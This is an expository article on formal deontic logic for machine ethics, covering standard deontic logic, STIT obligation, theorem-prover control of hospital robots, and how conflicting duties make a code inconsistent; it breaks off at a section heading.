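# Formal axiomatic systems for machine ethics: inference, consistency and decidability

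## Formal systems and the logic of obligation

A formal axiomatic system for machine ethics is a moral code written as a short list of axioms, in a logical language precise enough for a computer program to derive which actions are obligatory, permissible or forbidden. The derivations resemble everyday moral reasoning with every step spelled out. For example, if whoever borrows a car must return it by the agreed time, and Dana borrowed a friend's car and agreed to return it by noon, then Dana is obligated to return it by noon and forbidden to keep it longer. The rule about borrowed cars belongs to the *code*, the moral axioms that designers give a machine. The *theory* consists of the code and the non-moral facts and definitions used in the reasoning. The conclusions about Dana are *verdicts*, which classify actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden.

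In 2006 Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello proposed using formal logic to engineer "ethically correct" robots. Much of the appeal of this approach comes from two properties, consistency and decidability. If the axioms are consistent, no contradiction can be derived from them. If the system is decidable, a mechanical procedure can always determine, in a finite number of steps, whether a verdict follows from the axioms.

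The ambition to formalize ethics is much older than robots. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who hoped that calculation in a formal language would settle disputes, observed around 1670 that the permitted, the forbidden and the obligatory relate to one another as the possible, the impossible and the necessary do. In 1926 the Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally published the first formal system of *deontic logic*, a logic with operators for obligation, permission and prohibition. Mally wanted "an exact system of pure ethics", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mally’s Deontic Logic*, but his axioms had a fatal consequence, discussed below. Georg Henrik von Wright started afresh in a 1951 paper, from which most later work descends. In *Agency and deontic logic*, Horty (2001) argued that what an agent ought to do differs from what ought to be the case, and built a logic for the former.

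### The parts of a formal system

A formal system starts with a *language*, which consists of an alphabet of symbols and a grammar that fixes which strings of symbols count as formulas. The grammar exists largely to remove ambiguity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) gives the example "John is married, and Mary is single, or Joe is crazy", which has two readings; brackets force a choice between them. A hospital rule such as "staff and relatives with a pass may enter" is also ambiguous, and whoever formalizes it has to decide whether staff need a pass.

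*Axioms* are formulas that need no proof in the system. Logicians usually state them as schemas, which are patterns whose letters can be replaced by any formulas. *Rules of inference* allow new formulas to be derived from earlier ones. The best known is modus ponens, which allows "q" to be derived from "p" and "if p then q". A *proof* is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, and a *theorem* is the last line of a proof. A derivation from premises can also include the code and the facts as lines. Dana's case needs three premises. Here b means "Dana borrowed the car and agreed on noon", r means "Dana returns the car by noon", → means "if … then", and O means "it is obligatory that".

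1. b → Or (the code, applied to Dana)
2. b (a fact)
3. Or (from lines 1 and 2 by modus ponens)

Checking this list requires only comparing the shapes of the formulas, with no knowledge of cars or duties. A computer can therefore do the checking, and a person can audit the result.

So far the formulas are only strings. A *model* is an interpretation that gives them meaning and makes each one either true or false. A formula is *valid* if it is true in all models. An argument is valid if no model makes its premises true and its conclusion false. A model that does so is a *countermodel* to the argument.

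Provability concerns lists of symbols, while truth in all models concerns every situation the language can describe, so a proof is needed to show that the two coincide. A system is *sound* if everything provable in it is valid, so that no derivation leads from true premises to a false conclusion. A logic is *complete* if its rules can prove every valid formula. An unsound system could derive duties that the premises do not support, and an incomplete one might be unable to derive a duty that follows from the code. Even a complete logic does not guarantee that the code covers every case. If the code contains nothing about lending the car to a third person, the logic cannot derive a verdict on it.

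### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic, or SDL, is the system against which logicians measure the others. It adds the operator O to ordinary propositional logic, whose connectives are ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or") and →. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives it three axiom schemas:

- **TAUT**: every tautology, that is, every formula true by its connectives alone, such as p ∨ ¬p.
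- **K**: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If a conditional is obligatory and its "if" part is obligatory, so is its "then" part.
- **D**: Op → ¬O¬p. If something is obligatory, its opposite is not.

There are two rules. One is modus ponens. The other is *necessitation*: if p is a theorem, then Op is a theorem too.

Permission and prohibition are defined in terms of obligation, so they need no axioms of their own. Pp ("p is permissible") abbreviates ¬O¬p, and Fp ("p is forbidden") abbreviates O¬p. With these definitions, D becomes Op → Pp, which means that whatever is obligatory is also permissible.

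Deriving the second half of Dana's verdict, that failing to return the car is forbidden, now takes a few more steps. By definition, F¬r is O¬¬r.

1. r → ¬¬r (TAUT)
2. O(r → ¬¬r) (necessitation, from line 1)
3. O(r → ¬¬r) → (Or → O¬¬r) (K)
4. Or → O¬¬r (modus ponens, from lines 2 and 3)
5. Or (from the earlier derivation)
6. O¬¬r (modus ponens, from lines 4 and 5)

The reasoning in lines 1 to 4 works for any formulas p and q, so whenever p → q is a theorem, Op → Oq is too. This means that anything that follows logically from a duty is also a duty. Designers usually want this, but it leads to Ross's paradox, which Murakami (2007) uses against SDL in *Utilitarian Deontic Logic and a Sequel*. "The letter is posted" implies "the letter is posted or burned", so from the duty to post the letter SDL yields a duty to post it or burn it, which seems to make burning it acceptable. The paradox is less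 alarming than it sounds, since burning the letter still breaks the duty to post it, but it does show that O matches the English "ought" imperfectly.

A model of SDL is a set of possible worlds, each a complete way things might be. Each world has certain worlds that are acceptable from it, namely those in which everything obligatory in the first world is done. Op is true at a world if p holds in all the worlds acceptable from it, Pp if p holds in at least one of them, and Fp if p holds in none.

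Suppose there are three worlds. In the actual world, Dana keeps the car. In the second, Dana returns it by noon, and in the third, Dana returns it by noon and washes it. Suppose also that, from the standpoint of every world, the acceptable worlds are the two in which Dana returns the car. Then returning the car is obligatory, because it happens in both acceptable worlds. Washing it is permissible, and so is not washing it. In the actual world, Or (returning the car is obligatory) is true but r (Dana returns the car) is false, so this model is a countermodel to Or → r. Obligation differs from necessity in this respect, because whatever is necessary is true, but people sometimes break their obligations.

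Models of SDL must satisfy one condition, seriality, which requires every world to have at least one world acceptable from it. Axiom D depends on this condition because if Op and O¬p were both true at a world, p and ¬p would both have to hold in some acceptable world, which is impossible. Without seriality, a world could have no acceptable worlds, and every formula, even a contradiction, would be obligatory there, because any claim about all acceptable worlds is trivially true when there are none. SDL is sound and complete for serial models (McNamara 2010, *Supplement to Deontic Logic*), so its provable formulas are exactly those valid in these models.

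The necessitation rule is easy to misuse in machine ethics. It applies only to theorems, not to facts or anything that depends on them. Hakli and Negri (2010), in *Does the deduction theorem fail for modal logic?*, discuss an example of the mistake from the logician Melvin Fitting. If "it is raining" is added to the axioms of a logic of necessity, applying the rule gives the conclusion that it is necessarily raining. To prevent this, Hakli and Negri restrict necessitation to formulas derived without assumptions, and they show that "necessarily A" is then not derivable from "A".

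Misapplying necessitation does more damage in a deontic logic. If a theory contains both Or, the obligation to return the car, and ¬r, the fact that Dana did not return it, misapplied necessitation turns ¬r into O¬r. Axiom D derives ¬O¬r from Or, so the theory is contradictory. A robot reasoning this way could not record any broken duty without making its theory contradictory.

Mally's system of 1926 has a related problem with a different cause. One of its axioms lets a duty pass from B to C whenever "if B then C" happens to be true, whereas SDL requires it to be a theorem. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a sick thief ought to go to jail and, as things stand, would die there, so the thief ought to die. Mally's system also has a theorem that logical truths are obligatory. Any fact follows from a logical truth in this loose sense of "if … then", so every fact is obligatory. Karl Menger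 showed in 1939 that the converse is also a theorem, so that whatever is obligatory is a fact. This makes "A ought to be the case" equivalent to "A is the case", and the sign for "ought" is redundant.

### Agents and their choices

Standard deontic logic (SDL) cannot express who has a duty. "It ought to be that the candle is unlit" can be true even if nobody has a duty to put the candle out. One repair is to add an operator for "Jane brings it about that" and place the obligation operator O in front of it, so that "Jane ought to do this" means "it ought to be that Jane does this". This distinguishes Jane's duty not to light the candle, which leaves other people free to light it, from a duty to bring it about that the candle is unlit, which is stronger and may require her to lock it away.

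Horty objects to the repair with an example about gambling. A person can keep $5 or stake it on a coin toss, double or nothing, and only the money matters. In the best possible world the person gambles and ends up with $10, so it ought to be that the person gambles, whatever the odds. Yet hardly anyone would conclude that the person ought to gamble. Bartha (2002), in a review of *Agency and Deontic Logic*, calls the example "completely convincing" but notes that it counts only the gambler's money. If the bookmaker's losses count equally, all the outcomes are equally good. Bartha suggests replacing the bet with a decision about whether to allow research that might bring cheap energy or a nuclear disaster.

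Horty's alternative builds on *STIT logic*, which Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu developed for agents who "see to it that" something holds. A STIT model represents a moment of choice as a set of worlds, each a way things may turn out. Each agent's available choices are cells that partition this set, so every world lies in exactly one of the agent's cells. Choosing a cell rules out the worlds outside it but does not determine which world inside it comes about. The formula [i]p, "agent i sees to it that p", is true at a world if p holds throughout the cell of agent i that contains that world. Two further operators do not refer to any agent's choices. The formula □p is true if p holds in every world of the moment, so no agent can change it, and ◇p is true if p holds in at least one.

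The models also satisfy *independence of agents*, which requires that any combination of cells, one for each agent, have at least one world in common. One agent's choice therefore can't make another's unavailable. A model with two agents and two choices each needs at least four worlds to meet this condition.

In STIT logic, an agent sees to something only if the agent's choice guarantees it. McNamara, reviewing *Agency and Deontic Logic*, objects that this test is too strict. A person pulls a trigger and the bullet hits the victim, but a random gust of wind could have blown it off course. The shooter's choice did not guarantee the hit, so in STIT terms the shooter did not see to it that the victim was hit. McNamara thinks this "smacks of getting away with murder".

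Horty defines obligation using dominance, a concept from the theory of decisions under uncertainty. He assigns every world a numerical value, which is the same for all agents. One of an agent's choices, K, *weakly dominates* another, L, if, for each way the other agents might act, every outcome K would then leave open is at least as good as every outcome L would then leave open. K *strongly dominates* L if K weakly dominates L and L does not weakly dominate K. A choice is *optimal* if no other available choice strongly dominates it. The agent ought to see to it that p exactly when every optimal choice guarantees p.

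In the gamble, an agent who stakes the money ends up with either $10 or $0, and one who declines has $5. Neither choice dominates the other, so both are optimal and the agent has no duty either to gamble or to refrain.

The definition needs adjusting when an agent has infinitely many choices, because there may be no optimal one. In Murakami's example, a single agent picks a natural number and gets a result worth that number, so there is always a better pick. The agent is still obliged to pick a number above 2, but not to pick an even one. For p to be obligatory in such cases, Horty requires that for every choice that fails to guarantee p, there is a better choice that guarantees it, and that every choice better than that one also guarantees it.

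Dominance avoids the need for probabilities, but it yields fewer duties. McNamara supposes that someone has to be at an appointment and can get there only by car. At each junction another driver could run the light and kill them. Driving therefore does not dominate staying at home, so by Horty's definition there is no obligation to see to it that the appointment is kept. Since other people can spoil most of what anyone tries to do, McNamara concludes that the theory yields far too few obligations, which seems right for ordinary life. A designer who wants a robot to keep its appointments will need a theory with more than a ranking of outcomes and a dominance test.

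### Two cyclists

Lyon and van Berkel (2024), in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, mark the obligatory choices directly. They replace numerical values with a set of worlds for each agent i that are best from the standpoint of duty. This set must be non-empty, and if it contains one world of a cell it must contain the whole cell, so it consists of one or more complete choices. The formula ⊗ᵢp, "agent i ought to see to it that p", is true if p holds at every world in the set. The permission formula ⊖ᵢp is true if p holds at some world in the set. Horty's models translate into models of this kind, for which Lyon and van Berkel's proof rules are sound and complete.

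In one example, two cyclists, Jade and Kai, ride toward each other on a two-lane road. Each can keep left or right, and they collide if one goes left and the other right. British traffic law requires both to keep left.

| World | Jade | Kai | Collision | In Jade's obligatory choice | In Kai's obligatory choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | left | left | no | yes | yes |
| w2 | right | left | yes | no | yes |
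| w3 | left | right | yes | yes | no |
| w4 | right | right | no | no | no |

Jade's choices are the cells {w1, w3} and {w2, w4}, and Kai's are {w1, w2} and {w3, w4}. Each of Jade's cells shares exactly one world with each of Kai's, so the agents are independent. Jade's obligatory choice is {w1, w3}. She cycles on the left in both worlds, so "Jade ought to see to it that she cycles on the left" is true. This sentence is also true at w2 and w4, where she cycles on the right and breaks the law.

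She has no corresponding obligation to avoid a collision, because her obligatory choice contains w3, where she keeps left, Kai does not, and they crash. Her other choice doesn't guarantee a safe passage either, since that depends on Kai. If both do their duty, the only world left is w1, where they are safe. They are also safe at w4, where both break the law.

Since there is a collision at w3, applying the permission operator ⊖ to "there is a collision" gives a formula that is true for Jade. Lyon and van Berkel's reading of ⊖ turns this formula into "Jade is permitted to see to it that there is a collision". But she cannot see to that either, because each of her choices also contains a world without a collision. The formula means only that a collision is possible even if she does her duty. A program that reported it to a user as permission to cause a collision would badly mislead them, even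 though the formula is true.

An obligation, unlike a permission, always implies the ability to fulfil it. If ⊗ᵢp is true, p holds at every world in agent i's obligatory set. That set is not empty, and it contains the whole choice cell around each of its worlds, so the agent can see to it that p by choosing one of those cells. Lyon and van Berkel derive this principle, that ought implies can, as the theorem ⊗ᵢp → ◇[i]p. Ross's paradox still arises when obligations are assigned to agents. Since "p or q" holds wherever p does, an agent with a duty to see to it that p also has a duty to see to it that p or q.

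Jade's duty to keep left comes from the traffic law, which whoever builds the model has to write in, because ranking outcomes by safety would not produce the markings in the table. Suppose w1 and w4, the worlds without a crash, are equally good and better than w2 and w3. Jade then does better keeping left if Kai keeps left, and keeping right if Kai keeps right, so neither choice dominates and she has no duty to keep left. For keeping left to dominate, w3 would have to be at least as good as w4, which means that a crash in which Jade obeyed the law would count as no worse than two lawbreakers passing each other safely.

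## How an inference engine derives a verdict from axioms

A hospital's rules cannot mention every patient and every dose of medicine, so someone has to work out what the rules require in each case. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposed giving this job to a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs. A robot built this way performs an action only if the action can be proved permissible in a deontic logic that humans have selected.

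A robot could meet that condition by standing still, so Bringsjord and colleagues also require robots to perform every relevant action that is obligatory for them, except where the available actions tie or conflict.

In the four-step approach described in *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!* (Bringsjord, 2006), human overseers make the moral decisions in advance by selecting an ethical theory, principles and rules. Their selection is then written in a deontic logic, and that logic is implemented on a computer. From then on, every action the robot takes needs a proof that it is permissible, and the proof must be expressible in plain English.

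The method does not favor any ethical theory. A hospital could even combine theories, using a utilitarian rule for painkiller doses and a duty-based rule for mercy killing. Designers can also choose the logic. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents LogiKEy, a framework for encoding and combining different deontic logics inside a single, more expressive one.

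### Three bodies of formulas

The prover works from a theory with three bodies of formulas. In a hospital, the *moral code* would classify specific medical procedures, and on a battlefield it would include a rule against harming non-combatants, perhaps with a few exceptions. The *general non-moral truths* govern the code's vocabulary. If the code mentions deadlines, for example, the prover needs an axiom that "later than" is transitive. The *facts of the domain* describe the robot's workplace, including details such as a hospital's floor plan. Bringsjord and colleagues expected the theory to contain at most about four million formulas, which they thought the provers of 2006 could already handle fast enough.

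The prover needs all three. It cannot derive a duty to give anyone medicine from floor plans and facts about time alone. The code by itself yields mostly conditional duties, such as a duty to give a dose if it is due.

The facts a prover needs can be hard to obtain. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) describes a hospital robot that serves up to three patients and can detect when one of them calls, but not why. The patient may want a glass of water or need resuscitation, and the robot has only probabilities for these. Suppose its code contains a rule that resuscitating a patient comes before recharging the battery. The prover cannot apply the rule without a formula stating what the patient needs.

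### Instantiation and chaining

A derivation relies mainly on *instantiation*, which replaces the variables in a general rule with names, and *chaining*, which uses the conclusion of one step as a premise of another. Bringsjord and colleagues illustrate instantiation with a toy proof that Tom loves Mary. Its premises are that Mary loves Tom and that, for all x and y, if x loves y then y loves x. Substituting Mary for x and Tom for y gives "if Mary loves Tom, then Tom loves Mary", and the conclusion follows from this and the first premise. The proof is valid even though the general premise is false of actual people, and a proof from a bad moral axiom would be valid in the same way.

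Now suppose that R2, a robot nurse, has a dose of pain medication on its list.

1. For all events x, y and z, if x comes before y and y comes before z, then x comes before z. (general truth)
2. The dose falls due before the midnight round. (fact)
3. The midnight round comes before the end of R2's shift. (fact)
4. If the dose falls due before the midnight round, and the midnight round comes before the end of R2's shift, then the dose falls due before the end of R2's shift. (instance of line 1)
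5. The dose falls due before the end of R2's shift. (from lines 2, 3 and 4)
6. For every robot r and dose m, if m is on r's list and falls due before the end of r's shift, then r ought to give m. (code)
7. The dose is on R2's list. (fact)
8. If the dose is on R2's list and falls due before the end of R2's shift, then R2 ought to give it. (instance of line 6)
9. R2 ought to give the dose. (from lines 5, 7 and 8)

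Line 6 is a single axiom, but in a hospital with 40 robots and 300 doses a night it has 12,000 instances, one for each pairing of a robot with a dose. Nobody has to write these down. A prover can also work backwards. To check whether R2 ought to give the dose, it searches for a rule with a conclusion of that form, finds line 6, and tries to prove the rule's two conditions.

Bringsjord and colleagues want overseers to be able to read such proofs. They therefore favor natural deduction, in which one makes suppositions and later discharges them, much as mathematicians and philosophers do. Many automated provers instead use resolution, but hardly anyone except specialists can follow its proofs.

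### Two robots in intensive care

The main example in the 2006 paper is set in a hospital in 2020, where two robots work overnight in an intensive care unit. R1 looks after H1, who is on life support and should gradually recover. R2 looks after H2, who is in fair condition but in extreme pain and needs a very costly medication. Each robot can perform one unsavory action. R1 can perform *term*, ending H1's life support without authorization so that five people on waiting lists can have organs. R2 can perform *delay*, withholding H2's medication to save the hospital money.

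The four candidate codes are J, J*, O and O*. J is a harsh utilitarian code for R1, and J* extends it to R2. O is closer to common sense and governs R2, and O* extends it to R1. In the formulas below, each code's letter means "this code is in force". As in STIT logic, ⊗₁p means "R1 ought to see to it that p" and [1]p means "R1 sees to it that p". ⊗₂p and [2]p are the equivalents for R2.

- J → ⊗₁term
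- J* → J, and J* → ⊗₂delay
- O → ⊗₂¬delay
- O* → O, and O* → ⊗₁¬term

The paper's English paraphrase of J* gives R1, instead of R2, the duty to delay the medication. This error doesn't affect a prover, which works only from the formulas, but an overseer who approved the English version would have approved a different code from the one the prover uses.

Bringsjord and colleagues then rank the four possible outcomes. They use marks instead of numbers to avoid implying that the ranking has to be utilitarian.

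| R1 | R2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| keeps life support on | gives the medication | +!! (best) |
| keeps life support on | delays the medication | − |
| ends life support | gives the medication | −! |
| ends life support | delays the medication | −!! (worst) |

Each row becomes a formula. The top row, for instance, is ([1]¬term ∧ [2]¬delay) → (+!!).

One more premise connects duties with behavior. For each robot i, if i is obligated to see to it that it is obligated to see to it that p, then i does see to it that p (⊗ᵢ⊗ᵢp → [i]p). Bringsjord and colleagues call this assumption "natural and key", and Murakami, who retells the example, also lists it as key.

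The overseers ask the system, for each of the four codes, whether the best outcome follows if that code is in force. The answer is yes only for O*. Under J, R1 ends the life support. Under O, R2 gives the medication, but nothing in O concerns life support, so the prover cannot rule out that R1 ends it. J* provably leads to the worst outcome.

Bringsjord and colleagues describe the proofs as easy and leave them to the reader. For O*, the proof can go like this:

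1. O* (supposition)
2. O* → O (code)
3. O (from lines 1 and 2)
4. O → ⊗₂¬delay (code)
5. ⊗₂¬delay (from lines 3 and 4)
6. O* → ⊗₁¬term (code)
7. ⊗₁¬term (from lines 1 and 6)
8. ⊗₁⊗₁¬term (from line 7, if obligations are themselves obligatory)
9. ⊗₂⊗₂¬delay (from line 5, in the same way)
10. ⊗₁⊗₁¬term → [1]¬term (robots deliver)
11. ⊗₂⊗₂¬delay → [2]¬delay (robots deliver)
12. [1]¬term (from lines 8 and 10)
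13. [2]¬delay (from lines 9 and 11)
14. ([1]¬term ∧ [2]¬delay) → (+!!) (outcome formula)
15. (+!!) (from lines 12, 13 and 14)

### The assumption that robots deliver

Lines 8 and 9 need a justification. Bringsjord and colleagues distinguish an ordinary obligation, such as arriving at a meeting on time, from a more demanding kind, in which someone is obligated to be obligated. They assume that what is obligatory comes about only for the second kind.

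In Lyon and van Berkel's models, every obligation is of the demanding kind. Agent i has the same set of best worlds at every world, so ⊗ᵢp is true either at every world or at none. If it is true at every world, it is true at all of i's best worlds, so ⊗ᵢ⊗ᵢp is also true. The delivery assumption therefore amounts to ⊗ᵢp → [i]p, or "robots do what they ought".

The logic has no law that whatever is obligatory is the case, since Jade the cyclist breaks her duty to keep left whenever she rides on the right. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) discusses principles on which an obligation must be logically possible, actually possible, or within the agent's ability to fulfil, but none of these principles implies that the agent fulfils it. In *Computational Meta-Ethics*, Lokhorst (2011) designed a program that vets logics for use in robots, and one of its grounds for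 rejecting a logic is that "if A is obligatory, then A is the case" is a theorem.

Bringsjord and colleagues suggest that overseers could establish the delivery formula with the help of an interactive prover, because it has the same form as the theorem that whatever is possibly necessary is necessary. But that theorem concludes that something is necessary, so the matching conclusion about duty would be that something is obligatory. The formula ⊗ᵢ⊗ᵢp → ⊗ᵢp, which has this kind of conclusion, is valid in Lyon and van Berkel's models, but getting from an obligation to what the robot does requires a further premise.

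Adding the assumption as an axiom true at every world would not help either. Under O*, ⊗₁¬term is true at every world, so R1 would then keep the life support on at every world. R1 could not do wrong, and the code would have nothing to forbid. The assumption makes sense only as a claim about what the robots actually do.

The example therefore proves only that the best outcome follows if O* is in force, the outcome formulas are correct and both robots do what they ought. Whether they do depends on their hardware and the rest of their software. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, argue that control by deontic logic will be "at best dangerously brittle" unless engineers build it into a robot's operating system. A prover that runs alongside the control software is of little use if the motors can start without its approval.

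Even without the delivery assumption, the example can be used to prove that O* makes the best outcome obligatory. Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, rewrote it in SDL and added the assumption that the outcome formulas also hold in all acceptable worlds. They used the theorem prover Hyper to show that O* is inconsistent with the claim that it is permissible for the best outcome not to occur. The other three codes do not imply that the best outcome is obligatory. The proof took 0.048 seconds, or about 2.6 seconds including the translation of the formulas into Hyper's input format.

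Furbach and colleagues conclude that the best outcome "will come to pass" if O* is in force, which is more than they proved. Their axioms have a model in which O* is in force and R1 ends the life support anyway. In that model the best outcome occurs in all the acceptable worlds but not in the actual one.

### What the codes already contain

The engine contributes little to the intensive-care example, because whoever wrote O* had already decided the moral question. O* contains a formula stating that R1 ought not to end life support and, through O, another stating that R2 ought not to delay the medication. In the proof, the engine repeats these duties, applies the delivery assumption and looks up the outcome.

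Bringsjord and colleagues deliberately kept the example simple for a broad readership. A better test of the method would start from a general principle, such as a ban on ending anyone's life support without authorization, together with records of who authorized what. The prover would have to prove that *term* falls under the ban. But Bringsjord and colleagues expect real codes to classify every basic action available to a hospital robot. With such codes, the engine would mostly have to establish which classification fits the case.

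The ranking of outcomes is an input too. Suppose a hospital manager cared only about organs and money, and attached "+!!" to the outcome in which R1 ends the life support and R2 delays the medication. The same four queries would then select J*.

### Reasons for using logic

Bringsjord and colleagues give three reasons for controlling robots with logic. One is that ethicists already state their theories and dilemmas in sentences and reason from them, although utilitarians also attach numbers to outcomes. Another is that logic has been remarkably successful in computer science. Neither of these is much evidence that a robot controlled by logic would behave well.

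Their argument from trust is stronger. People can come to trust software by testing it or by proving that it will behave as intended. A program that has passed every test may still fail the next one. Bringsjord puts this more bluntly: "Enumerative induction will get us killed." A proof covers every case that satisfies its premises, including untried ones. If a new robot joins the hospital, the rule about doses applies to it without further trials.

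Still, the proof guarantees its conclusion only if its premises are true, and some of those need testing. Logic can replace trials of the robot's reasoning, but engineers will still have to check that its sensors identify the right patient and that its arm stops when the prover finds no proof of permissibility. Bringsjord and colleagues say they see no approach other than logic that could succeed, though they do not claim that none exists.

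### When the prover finds no verdict

The prover may fail to produce a verdict because the ethical code doesn't settle the question or because the search takes too long. According to Lyon and van Berkel, the 2005 implementation of the logic behind the intensive-care example could verify proofs, but its designers specified no search procedure that was guaranteed to stop.

In such cases, Bringsjord and colleagues have the robot suspend its behavior and consult a team of human overseers, who investigate whether the action is permissible, forbidden or obligatory. The overseers use an interactive reasoning system to query theorem provers and model finders (programs that search for countermodels), and use the answers in their own reasoning. In 2006, Bringsjord thought human help was necessary because machines are "such dim reasoners". Better provers would not remove the need for overseers, because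 an ethical code can leave a question undecided however well the machine reasons.

Overseers also need principles to apply. If ethicists and computer scientists cannot state any in clear English, Bringsjord and colleagues recommend against deploying robots in life-or-death situations.

Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, object to the idea that machines should stay out of cases where people disagree about what is right. They argue that deciding not to act is also a moral decision, as the debate over active and passive euthanasia illustrates, and that it gives up whatever good the machine could have done.

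In the intensive care unit, the harm from stopping depends on which robot stops. If R1 suspends its behavior and waits for the overseers, H1's life support stays on. If R2 does the same, H2 lies in pain without medication, a delay that O forbids. The robots work overnight, so the wait could be long. A hospital would have to decide in advance what each robot does while it waits, and should put that decision in the code.

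## Consistent codes and contradictory verdicts

A prover may find no verdict, which leaves a robot waiting, or it may find several that conflict. Suppose a robot guards a hospital's medicine store under two rules. It ought to unlock the door if the fire alarm sounds, so that people inside can get out, and it ought to keep the door locked if there is an intruder on the ward. If an intruder on the ward sets off the fire alarm, the prover derives both a duty to unlock the door and a duty to keep it locked.

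Such a system can be called "consistent" in three senses. The logic is consistent if its own axioms and rules prove no contradiction, the code is consistent if the logic derives none from the moral axioms, and the theory is consistent if the logic derives none from the moral axioms and the facts together. A consistent theory requires a consistent code, and a consistent code requires a consistent logic, but neither converse holds. The guard robot's logic may be consistent, and its two rules lead to no contradiction on most nights, but its theory becomes inconsistent when the alarm and the intruder coincide.

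Benzmüller and colleagues' LogiKEy framework separates the logic, the ethical theory and the application into layers, so designers can check the logic before building a theory on it.

### What follows from a contradiction

In classical logic, a single contradiction makes every formula provable. For any formulas p and q:

1. p ∧ ¬p (the contradiction)
2. (p ∧ ¬p) → q (TAUT)
3. q (modus ponens, from lines 1 and 2)

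Line 2 is a tautology because a conditional is false only if its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false, and here the "if" part is never true. The derivation works for any formula q, a result logicians call the principle of explosion. So q can be "the robot may give the dose" in one derivation and "the robot may not give the dose" in the next. An inconsistent theory therefore permits and forbids every action, including actions unrelated to the contradiction.

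Bringsjord and colleagues proposed a safeguard under which a robot acts only if it can prove that the action is permissible. Explosion defeats this safeguard, because a robot with an inconsistent theory can prove that every action is permissible and also that every action is obligatory. From a contradiction about a door, it could prove that it is obliged to end a patient's life support.

### Why SDL is consistent

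To prove that standard deontic logic (SDL) is consistent, write every permission and prohibition in terms of O and then erase every O. The axioms become formulas of ordinary propositional logic:

- **TAUT**: a tautology remains a tautology. For example, Op ∨ ¬Op becomes p ∨ ¬p. Erasing replaces each part of the form Op with the same formula throughout, and a tautology is true whatever formulas fill its places.
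- **K**: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq) becomes (p → q) → (p → q).
- **D**: Op → ¬O¬p becomes p → ¬¬p.

All of these are tautologies, and the rules derive only tautologies from tautologies. For modus ponens, if p and p → q are tautologies after the erasure, so is q. Necessitation only puts an O in front of a theorem, and the erasure removes it. Every theorem of SDL therefore becomes a tautology. A contradiction, p ∧ ¬p, would become another contradiction, which is not a tautology, so SDL cannot prove one.

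Erasing O amounts to imagining a single world, acceptable from its own standpoint, in which everyone does their duty. This makes consistency an easy test for a logic to pass. If Op ↔ p, the equivalence that ruined Mally's system, were added to SDL, erasing O would turn it into the tautology p ↔ p. The enlarged logic would therefore be consistent but useless for reasoning about duty.

### Conflicts of duty

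The consistency of SDL does not carry over to the codes that people write in it. A conflict of duties, in which an action and its omission are both obligatory, is enough to make a theory in SDL inconsistent:

1. Or (theory)
2. O¬r (theory)
3. Or → ¬O¬r (D)
4. ¬O¬r (modus ponens, from lines 1 and 3)

Lines 2 and 4 contradict each other. A consistent theory in SDL therefore never requires both an action and its omission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls axiom D "No Conflicts" and shows that the traditional division of actions into obligatory, optional and forbidden depends on it. Without D, the same action could be both obligatory and forbidden.

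The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* warn against confusing D with the principle that no contradiction is obligatory. That principle rules out a single duty to do the impossible, such as returning and not returning the car, whereas D rules out a pair of conflicting duties, each of which someone could fulfil on its own. In SDL the two principles are equivalent because, as McNamara points out, a duty to do r and a duty not to do r together imply a duty to do r ∧ ¬r.

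Conflicts among one agent's duties are also impossible in the STIT models of Lyon and van Berkel, because each agent has at least one obligatory choice, and no choice can guarantee both p and ¬p. Two agents' duties cannot conflict either. If R1 ought to keep a door open and R2 ought to keep it shut, each has an obligatory choice that guarantees its result. The independence of agents means that those two choices share a world, where the door would be both open and shut. A hospital that gave its robots these orders would have an inconsistent code, although each robot's own duties are consistent.

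### A duty to kill the boss

*First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning* (Benzmüller and Parent, 2018) applies automated provers to an inconsistent theory. The theory consists of two rules from the General Data Protection Regulation (the European Union's privacy law), one rule of the kind found in customer agreements, and one fact. In the formulas below, l means "the data are processed lawfully" and e means "the data are erased".

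1. Ol (the law)
2. ¬l → Oe (the law)
3. O(l → ¬e) (the agreement)
4. ¬l (the fact)

Lines 2 and 4 give Oe, a duty to erase the data. Lines 1 and 3, with axiom K, give O¬e, a duty to keep them. Four provers derived a contradiction. Provers also derived the duty to erase the data, the duty not to erase them, and a duty to kill the boss. None of the premises contains the symbol for killing the boss, which Benzmüller and Parent had added as a test.

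All four premises are needed for the contradiction. The three rules are consistent without the fact, but the fact is an ordinary one, since line 2 is meant for cases of unlawful processing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* derives a duty to apologize and a duty not to apologize from a similar set of premises, and concludes that the fault must lie in the formalization, in SDL or in people's intuitions.

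Deleting axiom D would not remove the unwanted duty. In a later version of the experiment, by Benzmüller and colleagues, that duty is to kill someone called Mary. D is among the premises listed for the proof of a contradiction, but not among those listed for the duty to kill Mary. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains why under the name "deontic explosion". The formula e → (¬e → k) is a tautology for any k, so necessitation makes it obligatory, and two uses of K turn it into Oe → (O¬e → Ok). Any conflict of duties therefore makes everything obligatory, with or without D.

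Without D, the premises would be formally consistent, since Oe and O¬e would no longer contradict each other, but the robot would still have a duty to kill Mary. Consistency rules out conflicting verdicts only if the logic treats them as contradictions. Benzmüller and Parent avoided the bad verdicts by switching to a logic that treats conditional duties differently. The next section discusses this and other responses to conflicts.

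### Proving consistency with a model

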